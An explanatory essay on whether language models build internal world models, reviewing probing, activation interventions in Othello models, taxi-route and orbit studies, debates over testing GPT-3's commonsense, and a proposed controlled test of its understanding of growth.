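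Researchers use three main methods, listed here from weakest to strongest. A probe tests whether they can read information about a domain from the model's hidden states. An activation intervention changes a hidden state to see whether the model's predictions change to match. A transfer test gives the model an unfamiliar situation or a new task to see whether it still relies on the domain's structure.

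### Probes and how they can mislead

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. To read the locations of cities, a researcher runs each city's name through the model and stores the hidden states as the rows of a matrix A. The true latitudes and longitudes go into a matrix Y. Training the probe means finding the weights W that give the smallest value of

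‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here ‖Y − AW‖² is the total squared error of the probe's predictions AW. The term λ‖W‖² penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without a regularization penalty, a probe can fit its training data even if the model's hidden states don't encode what the probe is trained to predict. If each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, a linear probe can generally fit any coordinates for 8,000 cities perfectly, including shuffled ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on cities it was not trained on.

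Held-out testing gives less protection when the same words occur in both the training and test data, because the probe can memorise an answer for each word. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher assigns each word a random label, uses that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model can't have learned the random labels, so any success must come from the probe. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task, the 97% is weak evidence about the model. It would be much stronger evidence if the control score were 50%.

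A related check is to train the probe on a network with random weights. Some information about the input survives even there, so the probe has to do better on the trained network.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to read places and dates from a model's hidden state at the last token of each name. They tested the Llama-2 base models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

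The table shows results for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models. R² is the share of the variation in the true coordinates or dates that the probe accounts for on held-out names, so a perfect score is 1. The 13-billion-parameter model scored between the other two every time.

| Names | Number | R², 7 billion | R², 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
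| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

An R² of 0.911 still gives a fairly rough map, because the typical error is about 30% of the spread of the places (√0.089 ≈ 0.30). More flexible, non-linear probes barely improved on these scores. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which means that much of the information is missing from the fixed token embeddings and appears only as the model processes a name. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference.

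However, the model might not have a map. Suppose its hidden states only record which country a place is in. A probe trained on true coordinates could learn that "France" means roughly 47° north and 2° east, and put every French town there. Most places would then land in about the right part of the world, but the coordinates would have come from the probe's training rather than the model.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far better than random. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the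 wrong absolute position. Leaving out New York boroughs raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than random. Leaving out whole centuries hardly changed the error for death dates (0.115 and 0.119).

Gurnee and Tegmark call the result for countries weak evidence that the model itself represents location, because the model could instead be using a hierarchy of categories that cross national borders, such as "Scandinavia" or "the Alps". The dates are better evidence of a continuous scale, because the probe could place a century it had never trained on.

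### Readable information and used information

A model may never use the information that a probe finds. A probe trains on the correct answers, so it can learn to infer them from information the model encodes for other purposes. For instance, a model needs to encode which language a name comes from to continue a text properly. "Villanueva" suggests Spanish, and a probe can turn that into a rough location even if no later layer of the model makes a similar inference. The model could also compute a location and then not use it.

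To test whether the model uses the features a probe finds, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found some that responded strongly to location or date, and took this as very strong evidence that the model uses these features. The finding shows that the model has components suited to reading or writing the features, but not how the features affect its output.

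They tested the effect on the output more directly with one neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of creative works. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and held the neuron at a series of values. This changed the predicted decade in every example they show. The model therefore uses that neuron when it dates these works, although a single neuron and a few famous titles can't show how it handles time in general.

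### Editing the board in Othello

An activation intervention tests whether a hidden state represents a fact that the model relies on. While the model is running, the researcher changes the state to represent a different fact, leaves the weights alone, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the state represents the fact and the model relies on it, the output should change in the specific way the researcher predicted.

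The best-known example uses Othello, a two-player board game on an 8 × 8 grid. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns each square, because a disc can change colour many times after someone plays it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one token, such as "A4", and the model was trained only to predict the next one. The training data included no description of the board, of which squares were neighbours, or of the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

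The model could not have memorised every game, because there are far too many. As a further check, the researchers trained another model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Still, only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other openings can lead to some of the same boards, so not all the positions were new to the model.

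"Emergent World Representations" trained probes on the internal activations of a GPT model that had learned to predict Othello moves, to read whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than on an untrained network. A non-linear probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares at its best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

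The intervention changed how the model's hidden state represented a single square. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the hidden state is changed to represent the white disc as black, the move traps nothing in that row, so the model should stop predicting it unless another line makes it legal.

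Li and colleagues made each change by adjusting the hidden state x in small steps until the probe read the new board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the new board, and α is the step size. This resembles ordinary training, except that it changes the hidden state instead of the weights. The edit had to be repeated at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board from earlier information.

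To score a prediction, the researchers took as many of the model's top moves as there were legal moves on the edited board. They then counted the illegal moves in that set and the legal moves missing from it. Editing reduced the average number of these errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Even on boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses the board state to choose moves.

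A second model, trained on roughly 112,000 games between championship players, did much worse. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe misclassified 9.4% of board squares. The smaller dataset is one likely reason. Another is that predicting expert games requires identifying good moves as well as legal ones.

### Why the first linear probes failed

Li and colleagues thought the model's record of the board was inherently non-linear. Their probes were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same model records, in a linear form, whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

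This explains the earlier failure. Let s be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then the disc is black when s × t = +1 and white when s × t = −1. A linear probe can read s, but it can't multiply s by t because it only adds numbers with fixed weights. A rule that identifies disc colors correctly on Black's turns therefore swaps them on White's turns.

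With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer, compared with 75% for the old ones. Editing the model's hidden state also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to it, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the more complicated method. Adding the vector for "empty" made the model treat an occupied square as vacant, with an average of 0.02 errors.

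A failed probe is poor evidence that a model lacks some structure. For example, a language model might represent directions as left or right relative to a traveller, and a linear probe trained to detect north and south could easily miss this.

Interventions also have weaknesses. A large enough change to a hidden state will disrupt almost any prediction, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size, or test a prediction as specific as the new set of legal moves. A successful edit shows only that the model uses the edited information, and the model may also reach the same output in other ways. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this. From about halfway through a game, their model often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing its representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted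 moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model seems to use the board alongside simpler methods that work when few squares are empty.

### General rules or local heuristics

Researchers also disagree about how such a model works out the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 LessWrong post which concluded that the Othello model relies on a "bag of heuristics", meaning many tricks that each cover a few situations. It also cites a similar finding about language models doing arithmetic.

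In Othello, a general rule would cover the capture of any discs trapped in a straight line, wherever they are on the board. A heuristic might cover only one case, such as a disc played on D3 capturing D4 if the player already owns D5. There are about 300 possible combinations of squares for capturing a single disc, and 20 million random games would include each of them a huge number of times. A model could therefore learn all of these captures one by one without connecting them.

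Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama-2. They report that all of them learned the board layout and had very similar board features, which they consider much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the earlier work. This result makes it less likely that the board representation was a quirk of one network. But local heuristics could also produce an accurate board, so we can't tell from more accurate board readings how the models compute it.

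Both sides may be right. A model can store the state of a domain and use it to make predictions, but still update it with hundreds of unconnected rules. The difference between understanding a domain and having many separate rules for it would matter in situations that training didn't cover. For example, someone who understands Othello could play on a larger board straight away, while someone with a separate rule for every square would need new rules.

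### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model has learned a domain. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns have 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, even though it has no record of the board.

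The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. The training data were sequences of directions, such as "north" and "east", between the start and end points of real rides on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models trained on the shortest routes, some on slightly varied ones and some on random walks. The models chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and often found the shortest route between two points.

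The researchers then tested two properties that any real map has.

- In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. Whatever is possible after one route is possible after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations.
- In the distinction test, two routes lead to different situations. The model should recognise the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

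A model accepts a turn if it assigns the turn a probability above a small threshold. Both tests check several turns ahead, because two intersections may have the same exits but different streets beyond them.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the map of the city. The street map they reconstructed from a model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that passed above others. The models' performance also broke down when the researchers forced detours.

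The threshold makes part of this hard to interpret. A model trained on shortest routes may correctly give a very low probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way. The test would then treat the model's output as ruling out the turn, although the low probability might only mean that the turn is unlikely.

### Predicting several turns at once

GPT-3's training scored it only on the next token at each position. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tested whether predicting further ahead would produce a better map. In multi-token prediction, the loss at position t covers the next K tokens:

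loss = −Σₖ ln p(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ), for k = 1 to K

If two routes are about to merge, their next turns may differ but their later turns will be the same. Predicting the later turns pushes the hidden states for the two routes closer together, which should help the model recognise that they lead to the same place.

The method can also teach a model false connections. One small demonstration used a model trained on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Predicting two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D, which was not in the data, because C and D both lead to E. To discourage such shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues trained the model's forecast of a later step to match the hidden state it computed on reaching that step. They also trained the forecast to be close to the embedding of the correct token.

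The table shows results for models trained on the shortest taxi routes. "Detours" is the share of routes that stayed legal and reached the destination when the researchers replaced the model's choice with another legal turn 1% of the time.

| Training | Valid routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 99.3% | 92.6% | 0.108 | 0.357 | 69.2% |
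| Eight tokens | 99.5% | 96.4% | 0.114 | 0.293 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens, with extra matching | 99.8% | 96.7% | 0.143 | 0.285 | 73.3% |

A true map would score 100%, or 1, in every column. The extra training slightly improved the compression and detour scores but made the models worse at telling different situations apart. Next-token prediction may encourage some of these errors, but changing the objective this way didn't remove them.

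In the model trained with ordinary next-token prediction, a probe could read the current intersection 92.6% of the time, yet the model scored only 0.108 on the compression test. Either the probe found information that the model doesn't use, or the compression test measures something other than knowledge of the map.

### A faithful map that the model misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas make a good case for the second explanation in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). They examined one of the original taxi models, a 48-layer network trained on random walks, and found an accurate map inside it.

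They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the hidden states with at least 90% accuracy. To check whether the model also represented how the streets connect, they inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's vector grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also found a "goal compass", a circular representation of the direction to the destination. When they set it to north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

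According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because it stops correctly representing its location on the map. It represents 4,516 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their vectors have to overlap. The average angle between an intersection and its closest neighbour is about 48° (a cosine of 0.67). Activating one intersection therefore partly activates others. When the signal for the current location weakens, the wrong intersection can become more active than the right one, and the model makes a turn that is illegal at its actual location.

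This happened mainly on unusual journeys. The typical training ride started 9 moves from its destination, while the rides Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map started a median of 32 moves away. On those long rides, the model made an illegal move 8.5% of the time. Removing the interfering signals cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The hidden states identified the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, on difficult continuations. Low compression scores in the multi-token study may therefore also overstate how badly its models learned the map.

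The defence has limits. Nearly a quarter of streets failed the strict version of the connection test, and the most detailed evidence concerns a model trained on random walks, which cover the city more evenly than shortest routes do. Even a perfect internal map would also be little help to a user crossing Manhattan if the model used it incorrectly. But the study gives a concrete example of the possibility Lenci raised about GPT-3, that a model can contain knowledge of a domain and fail to apply it.

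### What a model assumes about a new task

In their later study, Vafa and colleagues looked at how a model learns something new. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns, so a learner has to favour some over others, and this preference is called its inductive bias. Someone who has learned where north is should find it easier to learn a new rule about north than an arbitrary rule about street names.

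Their inductive-bias probe is a different kind of test from the probes that read hidden states. It works as follows.

1. The researchers choose a possible world model, such as the Othello board.
2. They make up a small task whose answers depend only on the state of that world. For Othello, they label every board 0 or 1 at random, and give two move sequences the same label if they lead to the same board.
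3. They fine-tune the model on 100 labelled examples and record its answers for new sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

A model that uses the board should nearly always give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers to sequences that lead to different boards. The researchers score these as

respecting the state = P(same answer | same state)

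distinguishing states = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

and rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a model that gives one answer to everything will respect the state perfectly and distinguish nothing.

Vafa and colleagues found weak inductive biases towards the Othello board in five types of network. The table compares a transformer trained to predict Othello moves with an untrained one. The last three rows show accuracy on separate tasks that depend on the board.

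| | Untrained | Trained to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinguishing boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether Black has more discs on the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves made the transformer much better at judging which colour has more discs, but didn't improve its inductive-bias scores. This gain is an exception to the pattern the researchers emphasise, that models with better scores tended to do better on these tasks. A likely reason is that knowing two boards are nearly identical helps with counting discs but not with predicting the probe's labels, which are random.

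The researchers also found that models were more likely to treat two boards alike if both had the same legal next moves. This makes sense for models trained to predict the next token, because differences in legal next moves matter most for the loss. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi model, but consider it useful because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still make a legal next turn.

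### From planetary orbits to Newton's law

The most memorable case comes from astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits very accurately, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The force F depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance r between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned something like Newton's law.

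Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of planetary positions. The model predicted the next position very well, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a program that repeated the last position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which force doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law all five times.

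One objection is that the test might be impossible, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. The researchers largely dealt with this by including two of the true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. A model that tended to fit forces with Newton's law could have worked out the rest from those two. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, and again failed to recover the law.

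Symbolic regression can also produce strange formulas whenever predictions are noisy, so the double cosine is probably not a law that the network applies. More importantly, nothing in the training rewarded knowledge of forces, because Kepler's geometry is enough to predict the orbits. The experiment is good evidence that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee the deeper theory, but it doesn't show that prediction can never produce one.

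Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from 2025. The prompt gave 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun and 10 true force values, labelled only as "outcomes", and the models had to predict the other 440. In the published example, the planet moves from about 27.0 to 25.6 units from the sun, so the force should rise by about 11%. Anyone who recognized the outcomes as gravitational forces could have calculated the rest from one known value. The models' predictions were mostly poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from them.

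The training data for these models surely included Newton's law many times, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems for each model, and it is now more than a year old. The researchers also couldn't fine-tune the models, so this was not the full inductive-bias probe.

The method is also limited, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers must specify a candidate world model before they can test for it. A low score shows that the model doesn't learn as if it used that candidate, but doesn't show what it uses instead. With colour, for example, a researcher would have to decide whether the state is a position on the hue circle, a point in a three-dimensional colour space or a basic colour name. A model could fail with one of these and pass with another. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*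 (2025) notes more generally that there is no agreed standard for testing world models and that different tests can lead to different conclusions.

### How much of this applies to GPT-3

The Othello model and GPT-3 are both transformers trained by next-token prediction, so the Othello experiments show that this kind of training can produce an internal record of a situation that the model uses to predict. This removes a general objection to the idea that GPT-3 could have learned such a record, but it doesn't make it likely that GPT-3 did so for any particular domain.

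Every token in the Othello data was a move on the same board, and almost every prediction depended on the board's state. A typical sentence in GPT-3's training text doesn't depend on compass directions, so tracking them would have reduced the loss much less than tracking the board did in Othello. The championship model's weaker representation of the board suggests that a transformer may learn even a simple domain imperfectly if the data are limited.

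In other ways, GPT-3 had an advantage. It has about 7,000 times as many parameters as the layers of the Othello model, which contain about 25 million. The taxi and orbit models learned only from turns and coordinates, whereas GPT-3's training text surely included explanations, such as statements of Newton's law, descriptions of Manhattan's street grid and statements that north is opposite south. So the small models' failures, like their successes, aren't direct evidence about GPT-3.

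Li and colleagues left open whether their results would extend to natural language, and suggested first studying language models whose training text includes game records. Zhong and colleagues also say they have not fully explored open-ended language.

Gurnee and Tegmark's work is the closest to GPT-3's case because the models they probed, Llama-2 and Pythia, learned from general text. The Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, but the largest one they probed has only 6.9 billion parameters. Llama-2 trained on 2 trillion tokens. The probes worked much better on Llama-2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the difference in training data explains this. GPT-3 had more parameters than any of these models but no more training data than Pythia, so it isn't clear which family it would have resembled. Someone with access to GPT-3's weights could probably have read a rough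 world map from them, since even the smaller models contained some geographical information. It is much less certain that GPT-3 used such a map to answer questions.

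## How to test GPT-3's understanding of one domain

Outsiders could test GPT-3 only by giving it prompts and reading its replies. They began in the summer of 2020 and soon disagreed about what a foolish reply proved. Each side found real faults in the other's tests, and a better test has to avoid all of those faults.

### Armstrong's tests of grounding

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted to make the symbol grounding problem measurable. He first defined grounding as a correlation between the variables in a mind or a text and features of the world. He then broadened this to include symbols that correlate highly with any set of features across many environments. A viewer's beliefs about the weather may correlate perfectly with the television forecast but only weakly with the actual weather, so we have to specify what the symbols are grounded in.

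Suppose GPT-3 has to continue a diary that often mentions the weather. It might only extend the pattern of the entries, or it might track the weather and work out the next entry from that. On most days both methods give the same result. But suppose the last entry ends with the writer promising to go away for two days without the diary if tomorrow is sunny. A model that tracks the weather and expects sun should predict no entry for those days. Armstrong suspected that GPT-3 would extend the textual pattern wherever that worked, because it is easier.

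Armstrong's first experiment was much less careful than this example. He wrote a list of rules for continuing a text, such as avoiding lists, spelling out numbers and switching to another language for every third sentence. The prompt then gave some lines of poetry and ended with "The problems began when I started to". GPT-3 continued with facts about the children's novel *Island of the Blue Dolphins* and broke nearly every rule. Armstrong concluded that it had treated the instructions as text to imitate and had shown no sign of understanding them.

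Commenters objected that the rules contradicted one another and that no continuation was clearly right. One recalled a classroom trick that most people fail, in which pupils must read a whole sheet of instructions before they start, and the last instruction is to write only their name. Another compared GPT-3's task to guessing a typist's next keystroke. After three numbered rules, the best guess is a fourth rule, however well the guesser understands the first three. A third commenter thought that unusual prompts generally reveal little, because GPT-3 learned to continue ordinary internet text. These objections are convincing, and the experiment is very weak evidence about what GPT-3 understood.

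In a later and better experiment, Armstrong and two collaborators gave text-davinci-001 a description of a woman's week in which every line repeated that she had died on Friday the 5th. The model assigned a probability of over 99.7% to her going to work at the office on Saturday. When the prompt mentioned her death only once, this fell to 43%, with 34% for "she was found dead", 11% for "she died", and about 11% for continuations in which she had the weekend off.

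The two continuations about her death were together slightly more likely than the wrong one (45% against 43%). A tester who looked only at the most likely continuation would have missed this. As a control, one commenter proposed changing the date of her death to Sunday the 7th. If "she was found dead" stayed just as likely on Saturday, GPT-3's prediction would depend on the word "died" and not on the date.

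Armstrong also imagined an encyclopedia written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. Nobody could use it without a short bilingual text as a key. He thought GPT-3's symbols were almost certainly ungrounded too. A commenter replied that enough text might make the key unnecessary, because both languages describe the same world. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a small key of this kind in their experiment when they showed it a few dozen labelled colours, which helped it name others.

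### Grape juice and the limits of prompting

In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticized GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one of their prompts, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

Marcus and Davis list all 157 of their test results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They include three versions of a story in which someone drinks bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant. At temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital in all three versions. Marcus and Davis counted these as successes. But GPT-3 also wrote that a person who drank grape juice died, so it may have predicted harm whatever the person drank.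 With more random settings, it wrote that the person who drank bleach took another gulp and thought it tasted OK.

They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that got good answers. The magazine article was even more selective. It includes one answer that suggests sawing a door in half to get a dining table through, and another that moves from a glass of lemonade to the Cremation Association of North America. For both prompts, the full list also contains a reasonable answer produced at a different setting.

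Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had early access to GPT-3, argues that such failures are often the tester's fault: "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." A psychologist wouldn't trust the IQ score of a child who was angry or didn't speak the language well, and people also fail simple questions. In one survey, about 4% of respondents agreed that lizard people rule the earth. Gwern also points out that better prompts raised GPT-3's score on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, from below chance to over 70%. The model hadn't changed, so its score with OpenAI's original prompt must have understated its ability.

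Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They showed that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly when the prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and offered two answers, "dangerous" and "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 had the knowledge.

Gwern's standard is also too generous if taken literally. A model that picks between two answers at random has a 50% chance of being right about the grape juice with one wording, and a 99.9% chance of being right at least once with ten (1 − 1/2¹⁰). The reworded prompt would have been much better evidence if GPT-3 had also answered "dangerous" when bleach replaced the grape juice.

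Davis (2022) also shows why tests need comparisons. A LessWrong user had claimed that GPT-3 could spot nonsense if the prompt told it to reply "yo be real". Davis suspected that it was only spotting unusual questions. He added "I don't know" as an option, but GPT-3 still replied "Yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. GPT-3 also correctly said that Buffalo would see a solar eclipse on April 8, 2024, but it gave the same answer for April 7.

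### Two hundred pairs about growth

Growth suits a fuller test because most people know the basic facts, and because a model can get a plausible but wrong answer by doing a sum, as GPT-3 did with Lenci's 60-year-old man. Each item describes a change in size and asks whether it could really have happened:

- Ana is 12. A year ago she was 150 cm tall, and now she is 157 cm tall.
- Ana is 45. A year ago she was 150 cm tall, and now she is 157 cm tall.

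The sum is the same in both items, so a model can tell them apart only by using Ana's age. It answers each item in a separate prompt and passes the pair only if it accepts the first and rejects the second. The numbers should be small, because Gwern blames some of GPT-3's poor arithmetic on the way its tokenizer splits text (*The Scaling Hypothesis*).

The test needs several kinds of pair, with 50 of each. If it always paired a tree with a man, a model could pass by accepting every tree.

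| What differs | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A girl of 12 grows 7 cm in a year | A woman of 45 grows 7 cm in a year |
| Species | A bamboo shoot grows 60 cm in a week | An oak seedling grows 60 cm in a week |
| Living or not (25 pairs) | A puppy gains 5 kg in two months | A brick gains 5 kg in two months |
| Living or not, reversed (25 pairs) | A snowdrift gets 40 cm higher overnight | A lawn gets 40 cm higher overnight |
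| Time | A boy grows 7 cm in a year | A boy grows 7 cm in a day |

A model that answers yes or no at random has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of passing each pair. Over 200 pairs it would pass about 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼ × ¾) ≈ 6.1. A score of 75 is about four standard deviations above 50, and a guesser would reach it less than once in 10,000 attempts. Favouring one answer doesn't help, because a model that says yes to every item with probability q passes a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than ¼.

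| How the model answers | Expected passes |
|---|---|
| Does the sum and accepts every item | 0 |
| Says yes nine times in ten, at random | 18 |
| Accepts growth in living things only | 25 |
| Says yes or no at random | 50 |
| Knows one pair in six and guesses the rest | 75 |
| Accepts growth in anything young | 75 |
| Makes no mistakes | 200 |

A score of 75 therefore rules out guessing, but a model could get it with very little knowledge. The model that accepts growth in anything young passes all the age pairs and the 25 pairs like the puppy and the brick, but none of the others. Researchers should report a score for each kind of pair, since the total doesn't show which kinds a model failed.

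The standard deviation of 6.1 is also correct only if the pairs are independent. Suppose the researchers wrote only 20 distinct pairs and made ten near-copies of each, and the model always treated the copies alike. The standard deviation for guessing would rise to 19.4, and a score of 75 would be only 1.3 standard deviations above chance.

### Controls

The researchers should try perhaps ten wordings on a separate set of practice pairs, keep the best one, and use it unchanged on the 200 test pairs. This gives the model a fair chance, as Gwern wants, without rewarding luck. If they instead ran all ten on the test pairs and reported the best score, that score would average about 59 for a model that guessed independently on each wording.

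Testers should also ask indirect questions, such as "How tall is Ana now?" The model rejects an item of this kind by objecting to it, and people who don't know which model wrote the reply can judge whether it objected. A base model may rarely object, because questions like this in its training text usually come from maths exercises, so the prompt should include examples of both sums and objections.

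Each item needs repeated samples, or the model's probabilities for each answer. Suppose a model answers the item about 45-year-old Ana with "yes" 40% of the time, "no" 35% and "that's impossible" 25%. At temperature 0 it will always say "yes", although it rejects the item in 60% of samples at temperature 1. According to *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, some widely shared examples of GPT-3's stupidity came from sampling at temperature 0.

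Researchers can use invented species to test whether the model can extend what it knows. They might write in the prompt that a velk grows for three years and then stays the same size for life, and then describe a two-year-old or nine-year-old velk that has grown 10 cm. They should reverse the pattern for half the species, so that the animal stays small for ten years and grows only after that. A model that only associates youth with growth would get both items in a reversed pair wrong.

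The researchers also need new items, because a model may have learned the answers to published ones. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 had once answered a question about a meaningless correlation with elaborate nonsense, but now gave the same sensible answer every time. OpenAI may have corrected the published failures, as the title suggests, or the change may have come from the tuned models that OpenAI had made the default that January. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports mixed results from a rerun of the juice prompts in June 2022. GPT-3 wrote that the person who drank lubricant gagged and spat it out, but also that the drink with suntan lotion in it still smelled and tasted the same.

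OpenAI never published GPT-3's training text, so outsiders can't check whether it contains their test items. They can search the web for close matches and keep their own items private until the test is over. They should also save every reply with its date and settings. One tester found that davinci-instruct-beta answered the same temperature-0 prompts differently in early and late 2023, although OpenAI hadn't announced a change.

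Finally, people should take the test, with each person seeing only one item from each pair. If people answer 96% of items correctly and their errors are independent, they will pass about 92% of pairs, so 184 out of 200 is a more realistic target than 200. Their answers will also expose bad items. For instance, surgeons can lengthen legs, so some people may accept that a woman of 45 grew 7 cm.

### What is still available

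Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on GPT-3 today. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw the original base models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) on January 4, 2024. It set the same date for the tuned versions, including text-davinci-003, and the GPT-3 text-embedding models. Some customers of Microsoft's cloud service could keep using certain GPT-3 models until June 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

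OpenAI replaced the base models with babbage-002 and davinci-002. It said programs that requested "davinci" would switch to davinci-002 automatically, so a study that used the old name after January 2024 probably tested the new model without reporting the change. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes a base model that was not trained to follow instructions and has knowledge up to September 2021. The original davinci's web crawl ended in 2019, so the two models learned from different text.

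OpenAI has almost certainly shut down the replacements as well. Its *Deprecations* scheduled both for shutdown on September 28, 2026, along with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had replaced the tuned models. A later list of models awaiting shutdown includes none of the three. Researchers can still reanalyse replies saved while GPT-3 was running, but they can't ask it new questions.

### Open models in GPT-3's place

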